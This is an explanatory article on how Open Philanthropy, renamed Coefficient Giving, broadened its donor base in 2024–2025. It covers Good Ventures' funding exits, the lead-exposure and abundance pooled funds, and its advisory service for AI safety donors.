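# How Open Philanthropy Took On Donors Beyond Good Ventures, 2024 to 2025

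## Why an organisation with one main funder began to seek others

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, is an American grantmaking and advisory organisation. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. It also works on global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research, housing and pandemic preparedness. For its first decade it advised essentially one funder, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. In 2024 and 2025 it began to raise and direct money from other donors, much of it for global health and economic growth.

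### Origins and division of labour

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to recommend charities backed by strong evidence. In 2011 GiveWell set up a research arm, GiveWell Labs, to look for giving opportunities of any kind in any field. That same year, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld met Tuna and Moskovitz, who planned to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes and had not settled on a cause.

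Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two groups would "act as a single team". They kept a common list of priorities, divided the research and put funding requests through one process. They did not merge, however, and each had full authority over its own money. If they could not agree, each would make its own choice, though Karnofsky noted that this had not yet happened.

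GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and an independent organisation on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that most staff by then worked on only one of the two projects, and that Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants could have harmed GiveWell's reputation for thorough, fairly uncontroversial work. As a limited liability company, the new organisation gave up a tax deduction on its running costs in return for the freedom to recommend investments, as well as gifts to advocacy groups without charitable status. The two organisations remain linked through their boards. Tuna sits on GiveWell's and Hassenfeld on Open Philanthropy's, according to GiveWell (2017), whose account runs to December 2025.

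Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, which has no full-time staff, decides whether to make them. Good Ventures reported that in 2023 it funded $575 million in grants recommended by Open Philanthropy and about $4 million in other areas of interest to the foundation. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in March 2024 in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that his organisation was not a foundation and did not ultimately control the resources of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who founded Good Ventures. The couple also have influence within Open Philanthropy. According to its *Governance*, they covered its operating costs in 2025 and held two of the four seats on each of its two boards.

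Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested in it. It made the subject a major priority for 2016, with one employee, Daniel Dewey, working on it full-time and two senior colleagues giving it significant time. It later grouped AI with pandemics and engineered pathogens under global catastrophic risks, the area where the lack of other large funders mattered most.

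### The plan to serve other donors

Tuna has said that she always intended the research to serve other donors too. She called it "shared infrastructure" in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy. Her account is retrospective, but earlier evidence supports it. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on Partnerships with External Donors*, wrote that Open Philanthropy hoped in the long run to make recommendations to a number of other philanthropists, and perhaps to work with some of them as closely as it did with Tuna and Moskovitz. He also explained why it was not yet trying to do so.

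The main obstacle to seeking other donors was the couple's own rate of giving. Spending down a fortune means giving away nearly all of it within the donors' lifetimes, which sets a target for each year. A hypothetical $12 billion fortune meant to last 30 years would have to be given away at $400 million a year, or faster if the investments grew. In 2018 Open Philanthropy's recommendations fell short of the couple's annual target. Good Ventures could already pay for most of what the staff thought worth funding, so Open Philanthropy had little to offer other donors. Karnofsky also wanted to improve the organisation's methods before promoting them.

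Criminal justice reform was an exception. Chloe Cockburn, who led that programme, saw far more opportunities than her budget allowed, and other donors gave, on her advice, a sum equal to more than a quarter of the giving she managed for Open Philanthropy. For Lewis Bollard in farm animal welfare, the figure was about 10%. These early experiments also showed that donors were more interested in Cockburn's recommendations, or in giving her money to allocate, than in adopting Open Philanthropy's whole process as Tuna and Moskovitz had.

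By 2024 the shortage of grants had eased. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending consistent with its founders' ambition, and Open Philanthropy could turn to the other half of the plan, seeking other donors. Berger had already mentioned an experiment with a multi-donor fund, which became the Lead Exposure Action Fund, in his March 2024 update. The search for other donors was therefore under way before Good Ventures announced any cuts.

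Events since 2022 had also made dependence on one fortune look riskier. The assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost value. By March 2024 they had regained only about half the loss. Late in 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks through his Future Fund. Berger said Open Philanthropy had wrongly expected the fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. Because of the collapse, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of future funding for that work by more than half.

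Open Philanthropy based its response partly on a rule of thumb about diminishing returns. Where it lacks clear data, it assumes that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent there. If the value of total funding F is k log F, one more dollar is worth k/F, so halving the total doubles the value of the next dollar. Open Philanthropy therefore planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it could find grants that met its standard. This made sense as a way to allocate one donor's money, but it would also have made the field more dependent on that donor.

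Berger also said in the same update that Tuna in particular had recently wanted to engage more and that Moskovitz had been thinking more about philanthropy. As a result, some decisions that staff would until recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input.

### The decision of June 2024

Three months later Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, the narrower lines of work inside its focus areas. These made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme, and it expected to keep increasing its giving in its existing areas. But by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It had already told the grantees immediately affected, and it said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

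The foundation attributed the exits to limits on its leaders' time. It said it had expanded quickly while working towards a rate of giving that would spend down its assets, and had not planned for the significant time and energy that each new cause and sub-cause required. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones "on which our leaders feel more bought in". It added that the exits were not a judgement on the value of the work, that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, and that it hoped other donors would fund some of them.

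Five percent of the 2023 total of $575 million is about $29 million a year, which is a great deal for a small field, though little for Good Ventures. Outsiders could not easily tell which fields were affected, because neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a question put to grantees later that year, noted the lack of one. Moskovitz said he was withholding detail on purpose because critics used any further information as grounds for attack.

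Most of what the public learned about the areas Good Ventures was leaving came from a discussion on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. Good Ventures had long supported the movement's organisations. One commenter listed wild animal welfare, all work on invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and gene editing, but was unsure how far the exit from gene editing extended. Berger himself named digital minds, meaning research on whether AI systems could matter morally for their own sake, as a potential new area that his staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Another participant wrote that the total farm animal welfare budget would stay the same, with the money moving to other strategies within it.

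Oliver Habryka thought the official description was too mild. He leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, the main website of the rationality community, a network of people who have long written about AI risk and reasoning. He concluded from an email and from what he had heard that Good Ventures was ruling out particular methods, associations and conclusions, and that this excluded some work that plainly served AI safety. Moskovitz did not entirely deny this. He wrote that he had first tried to exclude grants selectively, but his impressions of a grant when it was made did not predict whether he would come to regret it, so he had made broader exclusions. He said of the rationality community, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore".

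### Costs other than money

Habryka tried to explain why a small research field such as digital minds would use up more of a foundation's capacity than technical AI safety. He guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and suspected that the couple did not value these areas and wanted to avoid harm to their reputation and the other drawbacks of causes that looked weird. Moskovitz answered that he thought all of the areas valuable, at least in expectation. He first agreed that he wanted to avoid those drawbacks, and gave digital minds as an example because such work could lead people to think that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. When readers took him to be talking about public relations, he withdrew his agreement. He wrote that the drawbacks also included stress and demands on his energy, attention and political influence, and that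 he had less capacity for these than he had capital.

He gave two examples. Good Ventures' work in national politics made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in the work and put up with the anxiety. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time, however, without being persuaded that it deserved effort that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing. He had deferred to advice "for a really long time, until it became too much".

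One commenter asked why Good Ventures could not hand these burdens to Open Philanthropy, as it had the choice of grants. Moskovitz had already answered a similar proposal, that Good Ventures endow an independent organisation which would take the blame for unusual grants. He said he had once suggested the same thing, and his team had correctly told him that critics would not accept the excuse. Many people in San Francisco associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney for whom he had not voted, because of a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. A public clarification had helped only a little. Moskovitz therefore remained responsible for grants even when Open Philanthropy chose them. He was also unwilling to leave the choice to others. He wrote, more bluntly than the foundation had in its formal announcement, that he had disagreed with the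 results too often to trust by default, and that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either.

Some critics questioned whether the cuts would achieve their purpose. One commenter observed that most hostile press coverage of effective altruism in the previous year had concerned AI risk and FTX, and that Good Ventures was going to keep funding work on AI risk. Moskovitz agreed that bad press would continue and said only that less exposure would bring less of it.

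Moskovitz and Habryka also disagreed about what attracts new donors to a field. Habryka argued that open inquiry into strange questions had drawn in people who now gave independently of Good Ventures, among them Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders as its range widened, and he believed the two trends were related. The exits would make Good Ventures' money harder to replace if Habryka was right, and easier if Moskovitz was. Both men relied mostly on their own experience, and Moskovitz admitted that he saw no good way to settle the matter.

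### Reliance on one funder

Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to foresee it. He wrote that relying so heavily on one funder was "a structural risk", above all in global catastrophic risks. More donors would make the fields more stable directly, since a field with several sources of money can survive the loss of one. They would also help indirectly, by reducing the time and energy that Good Ventures had to spend on being such a disproportionately large funder. This indirect benefit is relevant to Moskovitz's complaint, because much of the strain he described came from being the only person critics and applicants could address.

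Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any recommendation likely to take up Good Ventures' limited attention, so Berger expected the best unfunded grants to look stronger to other donors. He had always planned to support other philanthropists once Good Ventures reached its spending targets, but the June decision brought the date forward. He invited applications to lead a new partnerships function, and enquiries from philanthropists with more than $1 million a year to put into new cause areas. Liz Givens, who had spent two decades building fundraising teams, took the post in December 2024.

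Habryka thought this change came late. He wrote that he had worked for years on projects meant to bring in more funders, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for them and repeatedly discouraged him from the work. The projects he named were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, and Lightspeed Grants, a later programme. He considered Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how centralised funding had become.

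Another commenter was surprised. Tallinn already wanted to give large sums and these projects helped him do so, so it seemed natural to the commenter that he would pay for them. The commenter added that money from Open Philanthropy would have made the projects look like an extension of it rather than an independent source of funding. Habryka replied that he had built Lightspeed so that donors beyond Tallinn could use it, and that he had asked for development and operating costs, not for money to grant out. He conceded that leaving Tallinn to pay was not a crazy decision. He thought more damage had come from discouragement he had picked up mostly in conversations with staff and people close to them. His recollection of these informal conversations is hard to check. The refusal to fund Lightspeed is better established, but the other commenter had offered a reasonable explanation for it.

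Moskovitz largely agreed with Habryka about the history. He was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka, and said he regretted the lost time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it. He had not thought two large funders were enough, but he had taken FTX's arrival as a sign that more were coming. After FTX collapsed, he became fixated on the problem again.

The two still differed over whether new donors should work through Open Philanthropy. Habryka doubted that its staff could advise anyone else without considering Moskovitz's reputation, and thought that a donor bringing more than about $200 million would do better to have some of the staff leave and set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz replied that his power came from the lack of other money, not from formal control, and that he would gladly leave the board or enlarge it to dilute his vote. He did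 not mind if donors preferred other organisations. Habryka's worry has some support, since the couple still held half the seats on the boards in 2025. But Moskovitz also had a point, because a board seat matters less to a programme officer who can take a rejected grant to another donor.

### What happened to the grantees

Some groups found replacement money within months, though most of it had an end date. Open Philanthropy had supplied about half the budget of the Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of animals in the wild. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, planned to fill that gap at least until the end of 2026. Even so, the group set aside $670,000 rather than $2 million for grants to other researchers, because it was unsure it could sustain the programme after Open Philanthropy's exit, according to *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans*. It also expected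 to make almost no new hires.

Good Ventures made a final payment to some grantees to ease the end of its funding. New York University's Wild Animal Welfare programme received $200,000 for operational support in July 2024, which Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* describes as an "exit grant". The Navigation Fund then supported the programme for about another year and a half.

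Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals, had a more mixed experience. The Navigation Fund committed to sustain its insect welfare research through 2026, but some months after the announcement a staff member reported that its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The staff member also gave a speculative estimate that the change had cost the organisation significant funding for work on digital sentience. The organisation had raised some replacement money but had no long-term commitments. The staff member worried less about the next year or two than about the years after that.

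In these accounts, part of what Good Ventures had hoped for happened, as another funder quickly stepped in. But it was the same foundation in each case, so the animal groups had largely exchanged one dominant supporter for another.

### The partial reversal of October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider a wider range of proposals in right-of-center AI policy and in a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy, the study of what most affects humanity's long-term course. It would decide on these case by case until it had clearer rules. Berger did not mention wild animals or invertebrates.

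The item on conservative policy related to an earlier dispute. In late 2024 Habryka had complained that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to fund anything associated with the American right. Others disagreed and pointed to past grants, including support for a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union in 2021, but none of their examples concerned AI. Good Ventures was now willing to look at a "wider range", which suggests that the range had indeed been narrow in AI.

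None of this greatly changed Berger's view, because Open Philanthropy was by then working more and more with other donors. He expected to be able to direct money to the most promising opportunities whether or not they suited Good Ventures. In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz had acknowledged that the staff had no one else to refer grants to if they did not suit Good Ventures.

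## Pooled funds for lead poisoning and economic growth

A pooled fund combines money from several donors, and one team grants it out under a shared strategy. Open Philanthropy launched its first, the Lead Exposure Action Fund (LEAF), on 23 September 2024 to reduce lead poisoning in poorer countries. The Abundance and Growth Fund followed on 11 March 2025 and mainly supports policy reform in the United States. In AI safety, Open Philanthropy instead mostly advised donors one at a time.

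### How a pooled fund works

Open Philanthropy chooses causes by three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little funding it gets from others, and how much good additional funding could do. According to Coefficient Giving, staff applied these criteria to lead by first comparing the harm it does with the philanthropic money spent on it. They then studied how lead damages health and commissioned new research on its educational and economic effects, where the evidence was less clear. They also made small exploratory grants to test whether anyone could reduce exposure cheaply on a large scale. In 2023 they began developing a four-year strategy, and over the following year they recruited donors to fund it.

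Most donors therefore join after the staff have chosen the cause and drafted the plan, and the staff then choose the grants too. They can pass part of the grant selection to a grantee, as they have with the Center for Global Development, a think tank that LEAF supports. With money from Coefficient Giving, the Center for Global Development (2026) is offering up to $5 million for research on lead, and its own panel reviews the applications. A first round in 2024 gave about $1 million to nine projects.

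Donors can see LEAF's grants on the fund's own website. LEAF lists them there because Open Philanthropy regarded the fund as a grantee that makes its own grants. The fund appeared in Open Philanthropy's database as a single $20 million grant from Good Ventures, according to Open Philanthropy's *LEAF*. Each fund's page now also names the contributors who agree to be named, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

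Berger described the advantages of pooled funds in March 2025. Donors share staff and expertise they would otherwise build themselves, and they can learn together. Programme officers can decide quickly. A grantee can go to one fund instead of piecing together money from many sources. The main drawback for Open Philanthropy is the early work of defining a strategy and finding partners. Donors give up control over individual grants, but Coefficient Giving offers custom grant portfolios to those who want to keep it.

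Even Good Ventures, which normally decides on each of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, gave up that decision for its share of LEAF by making a single four-year commitment. A pooled fund therefore also takes less attention from Good Ventures' leaders, who had said their attention was limited, although neither organisation gave this as a reason for creating LEAF.

### The early work on lead

LEAF grew out of work that began at GiveWell in 2019. James Snowden led that work there and later at Open Philanthropy. In *AMA, James Snowden, Open Philanthropy*, shortly after LEAF's launch, he recalled that GiveWell was not funding policy work when a colleague first looked at lead, and that for years he could give the subject only a fraction of his time. Between 2019 and 2021, a review persuaded him that the typical child in a low- or middle-income country had elevated blood lead by American standards.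 He regretted the delay. By the estimates he used, lead exposure killed 6 million people in the four years before he recommended substantial grants.

He offered several reasons why other funders had also overlooked lead. Much health funding goes to particular diseases, and lead contributes to many. Most of the harm comes from small risks spread across whole populations, so nobody can identify the victims. Blood lead levels had also fallen in rich countries after they removed lead from petrol, and people may have assumed the problem was solved everywhere.

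Two cases featured heavily in the argument for a larger effort. In Bangladesh, a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric, and the country's food safety authority responded with fines, monitoring and education. A follow-up study suggested blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund*. In Malawi, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity that works mainly on paint, helped the national standards bureau improve its testing. The market share of consumer paint containing lead dropped from 67% to 24% between 2021 and 2023.

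Coefficient Giving presents both cases as places where exploratory grants made through GiveWell did better than expected. Snowden's account suggests the grants were less decisive. Hearing about researcher Jenna Forsyth's work on turmeric helped convince him to fund lead work at all, so part of her work came before the money. GiveWell nearly supported LEEP while he was there, but he had doubts about how much paint contributed to exposure, and he later said he appreciated the other funders who had stepped in. The two cases are good evidence that governments can reduce exposure, but weaker evidence of what Open Philanthropy's own grants achieved.

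### Donors and the wider partnership

Open Philanthropy opened an ordinary grant programme on lead in October 2023. The philanthropist Lucinda Southworth suggested a pooled fund. Coefficient Giving (2025) does not name her, but wrote that the donor who suggested it had worked with the organisation before and had independently settled on lead while exploring environmental toxins.

LEAF opened with $104 million to allocate by the end of 2027. Besides Southworth and Good Ventures, the named donors were the Gates Foundation, the ELMA Foundation, the Alpha Epsilon Fund, the Livelihood Impact Fund and the 10x Better Foundation. By November 2025 the total had passed $125 million, from twelve partners. Good Ventures had committed $20 million, so outside donors supplied about 81% of the original sum and, if Good Ventures added nothing later, about 84% of the larger total.

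Snowden thought the fund's measurable goals and the use of comparisons had helped win donors over. People who knew the field could see how little $15 million a year was against 1.5 million deaths. Others responded better to hearing that lead was estimated to kill more people than HIV/AIDS and malaria combined and received about a thousandth of the funding. The story of Forsyth's work in Bangladesh, with an estimate that it would save 20,000 lives, also impressed donors.

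On the day LEAF launched, Open Philanthropy also co-founded the Partnership for a Lead-Free Future, which brings together governments, aid agencies and funders. Devex's *USAID, UNICEF announce $150M partnership for a lead-free future* reported 20 founding countries, a secretariat at UNICEF and $25 million from USAID, the US government's aid agency. The $150 million in the headline includes LEAF's $104 million. The rest was to come from other donors through 2030, according to the Clinton Foundation's *Toward a world where all children grow up free from lead exposure*.

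The partnership coordinates this money but does not appear to hold it. The Center for Global Development expected most of it to go directly from funders to the governments and organisations doing the work. LEAF's grants therefore did not depend on USAID's contribution, which mattered within months, when turmoil at the agency disrupted other aid programmes.

### What LEAF funds and its results so far

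The fund's strategy has three parts: measurement (finding out how many people have been exposed and to what), mitigation (removing the sources), and "mainstreaming" (persuading governments and other funders to take up the problem). Early grants supported work by the charity Pure Earth on battery recycling in Indonesia and cookware in India, a new method for testing paint, and a working group of experts in India.

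Coefficient Giving's *How we're fighting lead exposure* sets targets for the end of 2027. By then, for example:

- at least four countries that lacked nationally representative surveys of blood lead should have them;
- at least ten countries should have largely eliminated lead paint, meaning that a survey has confirmed at least 80% of paint by market volume to be lead-free;
- funders outside LEAF should be committing at least $50 million a year, up from about $5 million.

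Each target is a median forecast rather than an aspiration. Staff think the fund is as likely to exceed it as to miss it, so missing about half of the targets would be an ordinary result. They also track a pessimistic outcome at the 20th percentile and an optimistic one at the 80th.

Paint and spices receive most of the direct effort. Snowden explained that manufacturers have only weak economic reasons to put lead in them, and that production is concentrated enough to regulate. Batteries are harder to address. They use about 80% of the world's lead, and informal recycling poisons people nearby, but he knew of no established way to regulate it. According to LEAD Action News' *PLF Update on Progress, Partnerships, and the Path Ahead* (2026), a Center for Global Development working paper has since estimated that recycling batteries may cause about a third of the lead exposure in poorer countries.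 The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 90%, but even 20% would be a large part of the problem that the methods LEAF knows best don't address.

Coefficient Giving's first-year results are mostly about activity and money. Through the partnership, 31 governments committed to serious policy action. Seven surveys of blood lead were complete or under way, with more than 20 planned. Annual funding for lead work rose from under $15 million to over $70 million. Coefficient Giving did not say how much of the $70 million came through LEAF, so the figure does not show how close other funders are to the $50 million target. According to Coefficient Giving's *Lead Exposure Action Fund*, LEAF had made more than 20 grants worth over $60 million by early 2026. This was about half of what its donors had committed.

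Grantees have grown too. Pure Earth's *2025 Global Lead Program Report* (2026) describes new offices in Brazil and Ethiopia and a 40% increase in staff, and credits LEAF alongside Bloomberg Philanthropies, the British government and others. In 2026 Pure Earth won a large multi-year grant from the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at TED, to work with more than 20 governments. This grant is a clearer sign of money coming from other sources than the $70 million is.

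LEEP's *2025 in Review* reports paint programmes in 40 countries. In Pakistan, a follow-up study suggested that the market share of brands selling lead paint for home use fell from about 88% in 2021 to 41% in 2024. Nearly all of that period came before LEAF, so the study supports the approach that the fund is paying to extend but provides little evidence about the fund itself.

### How many people lead kills

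Coefficient Giving has used two figures for annual deaths from lead poisoning. It gave 1.5 million, from the Global Burden of Disease study, in the launch announcement and in the later description of its pooled funds. In the essay announcing its change of name, it gave around 1 million without explaining the difference. Pure Earth puts the toll at 3.5 million, and a Stanford University news release gives about 5 million.

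Researchers cannot count deaths from lead individually, so they estimate how much lead adds to common conditions such as heart disease. The case for calling lead neglected holds on either of Coefficient Giving's two figures for the death toll, since funding of $15 million a year comes to $10 per death on the higher figure and $15 on the lower. The choice of figure matters more for estimating what a grant achieves, because if the true toll is a third lower, a grant that removes the same share of exposure prevents a third fewer deaths.

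### The Abundance and Growth Fund

Open Philanthropy had less to learn for its second fund because it had worked in much of the area for years. It had supported housing reform since 2015, with almost $27 million in grants, and innovation policy since 2021, with over $20 million. Encouraged by LEAF, staff asked like-minded donors whether they would join a similar fund for economic growth. According to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025), the fund would provide at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures committed $60 million, and other private donors matched it. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, also contributed.

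The fund's premise is that regulation and slow-moving institutions make housing, energy and new technology scarcer and more expensive than they need to be. It generally pays people to change policy and seldom funds the inventing or building itself. *Coefficient Giving's Apply for a Grant from the Abundance and Growth Fund* lists several areas:

- more housing, especially in expensive cities;
- faster permits for energy infrastructure;
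- simpler approval of clinical trials;
- more visas for scientists and inventors;
- better institutions for science and innovation;
- governments that are more capable of carrying out their own policies.

It also supports the "abundance" and "progress studies" movements, whose members work on these questions. Staff estimate a grant's effect on incomes and health where they can, and look for a minimum level of cost-effectiveness.

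The new fund absorbed the existing housing and innovation programmes, along with their leadership. Matt Clancy, an economist who ran the innovation programme, led the fund temporarily when it launched. He became its permanent leader in May 2025 after a competitive search, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025). He then built a larger team, with Alex Armlovich on housing, Jordan Dworkin on innovation, Willow Latham-Proença on energy and the journalist Dylan Matthews on state capacity and new areas.

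Some staff have close ties to the groups the organisation funds. Clancy is a senior fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy helped found. Caleb Watney, the institute's co-founder, joined Coefficient Giving in 2026 to oversee public policy work that includes the fund. Such ties bring expertise, but they also give outside donors, who do not approve each grant, a reason to care how the staff handle conflicts of interest.

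Open Philanthropy chose a three-year term because political conditions can change quickly. It thought three years was long enough to see early signs of progress and short enough to change course. The fund can cite victories such as New York City's "City of Yes" zoning reform, though that passed before the fund existed, with help from an earlier grantee. The city expects the reform to produce 80,000 homes over 15 years.

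### Adding money to an existing programme

A donor can also add money to one of Open Philanthropy's own programmes without a new fund. Berger's example was the Livelihood Impact Fund, which had already given to LEAF and agreed to help expand a new programme on economic growth in low- and middle-income countries. He did not say how much the fund would give. The programme was to make at least $30 million in grants over three years.

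Open Philanthropy had long thought that economic growth was central to reducing extreme poverty, but doubted that philanthropists could do much to speed it up. It changed its mind because of a set of exploratory grants. The work is now the Global Growth Fund, led by Justin Sandefur, an economist from the Center for Global Development, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

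For the donor, this is much like joining a pooled fund, since Open Philanthropy's staff run the programme. It is quicker to arrange because nobody has to assemble a coalition first, but Berger thought it less likely to bring in a large sum.

### New money and existing work

Donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz supplied about four-fifths of LEAF's original money and half of the Abundance and Growth Fund's. These shares don't measure how much additional money reached the field, because donors may have redirected gifts they would have made anyway.

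A rough estimate from the published figures is that about $16 million a year of LEAF's money was new to the lead field. Before LEAF, the field received about $15 million a year, of which only about $5 million came from funders outside LEAF, so LEAF's contributors and their partners had been giving roughly $10 million. LEAF's original $104 million comes to $26 million a year over four years. If this replaced the earlier $10 million, total funding would rise to about $31 million a year, which fits Open Philanthropy's forecast at the launch that LEAF would roughly double spending. Some of the new money might have arrived without a pooled fund, since Southworth had already decided to work on lead.

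The Abundance and Growth Fund took over more existing work, but also enlarged that work considerably. Open Philanthropy said the fund would nearly triple its earlier commitments, apparently comparing $120 million with the roughly $47 million it had granted before. But the earlier grants were spread over as much as ten years and averaged about $8 million a year, compared with $40 million a year for the fund. If the old programmes had continued at that average, they would have used about a fifth of the $120 million. They would probably have used more, because their spending may well have been growing.

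Fungibility makes both estimates less certain. When an outside donor pays for work that Good Ventures would otherwise have funded, Good Ventures can spend its own money elsewhere, and the gift adds less to the cause than the donor intended. Berger acknowledged this risk in March 2025 and said that Open Philanthropy did not yet have clear principles for handling it, beyond telling donors about the risks and safeguards in each case. The risk is greater for the Abundance and Growth Fund, because Good Ventures had funded housing and innovation policy for years and could have expanded that work alone. In LEAF, outside donors committed several times what Good Ventures had been spending on lead, so their money could not have merely replaced Good Ventures' spending.

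## Advising individual donors on AI safety

Open Philanthropy recommended AI safety grants to donors individually rather than creating a pooled fund, and each donor decided which grants to make, much as Good Ventures did. Programme officers had given this kind of advice informally for years. In 2024 the organisation assigned more staff to it, and Berger reported in March 2025 that it had recommended tens of millions of dollars in grants to dozens of donors, across nearly all its causes. In 2024 it also advertised for a Director of Partnerships to work across at least global health and AI safety, a job that Liz Givens took.

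### How the service works

A prospective donor usually starts with a call. In *Day in the Life*, an account of her work advising donors on global health and wellbeing, Larsen (2026) describes asking many questions to learn what might interest the caller. One person cared about fixing peer review, so she described the Abundance and Growth Fund. Another liked the organisation's general philosophy, and she went through everything from global health to farm animals.

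Donors who are new to a field can take a course of study before giving. Coefficient Giving's *Learning journeys* describes one for a philanthropist who was considering global health in early 2025. Staff wrote a syllabus on the field's main problems, its funders and the gaps they left, and how funders judge progress. The philanthropist then had eight sessions with staff and outside experts, and staff adapted the later ones as they learned what the philanthropist cared about. At the end, staff recommended a set of grants, which they would also manage. Many AI donors probably need less teaching. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships*, a 2026 advertisement for a job advising donors on global catastrophic risks, describes these donors as "deeply informed about AI developments".

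The main product is a custom grant portfolio, a set of recommendations for one donor. One of the three examples in Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* is a private donor who works with the staff on AI safety and farm animal welfare and selects grants one by one. Staff vet grantees and send donors recommendations monthly, quarterly or annually. Donors can pay grantees themselves or leave the contracts, payments and reporting to Coefficient Giving. A custom portfolio takes more staff time than a pooled fund because staff have to match grants to each donor and explain them.

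Staff will also help donors assess other opportunities and introduce them to funds run by other organisations. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), posted on 2 October, makes this offer to AI donors. Open Philanthropy (2025) credited the post to Berger and Givens in its November newsletter. The service is free to donors. Tuna and Moskovitz covered Open Philanthropy's operating costs in 2025, so they were in effect paying for the advice that other donors received.

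### The minimum gift

The amount a donor needed to give to get advice fell during 2025. In June 2024 Berger invited enquiries from people who had more than $1 million a year to give to new causes. In March 2025 he wrote that Open Philanthropy typically advised partners who wanted recommendations on at least $1 million in annual donations. By October it was inviting AI safety donors who planned to give $250,000 a year. In November Berger said there was no firm minimum, though the service would concentrate on major donors, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). Larsen's invitation in April 2026 was to people considering giving "over six figures annually", presumably more than $100,000.

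Open Philanthropy did not explain the reduction. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the $1 million in March applied to giving across all causes and the $250,000 in October applied to AI safety alone. According to Coefficient Giving, the partnerships team grew from two people to ten during 2025, and the extra staff probably made smaller donors easier to serve.

### The case for more AI safety funders

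Berger and Givens gave four reasons why new donors could have an unusually large effect.

The simplest reason was that Good Ventures turns down some grants that Open Philanthropy's staff consider outstanding. They gave the example of conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy. Good Ventures had partly reopened this area the day before, which weakened the example, but staff could still expect to find good grants that it would refuse.

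They also argued that the source of money matters more in policy work than in delivering services. A conservative group benefits from funders whom others can recognise as conservative, and a group working on European policy benefits from European funders. This fits a wider aim that Berger and Oehlsen described in an earlier post in the series, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, where they called it crucial to preserve the prospect of support from both American parties.

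Berger and Givens gave this as the reason Open Philanthropy typically advised AI donors separately. A pooled fund would weaken the benefit because the grantee receives one grant from one manager and the individual donors are harder to see. A grantee trying to limit its dependence on any single funder might also count the whole pool as one source.

The argument does not rule out pooled funds for policy work in general, since the Abundance and Growth Fund is one. AI safety may differ because its politics are more hostile. Berger wrote that the debate became "increasingly polarized and adversarial" in 2024, and critics had already accused Open Philanthropy of having too much influence over it. Advising donors individually does not fully solve this problem either, because a critic who learned that a conservative donor had chosen a grant from Open Philanthropy's list might still treat the money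 as Open Philanthropy's.

Another reason was that a dominant funder's mistakes affect the whole field. Open Philanthropy had been slow to recognise that advances in AI were making technical safety research more productive, and Berger and Givens were glad that a smaller fund had been paying for some of it in the meantime. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of the field's funders, estimates that Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in grants in 2025, roughly 72% of the total for all the funders listed. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice.

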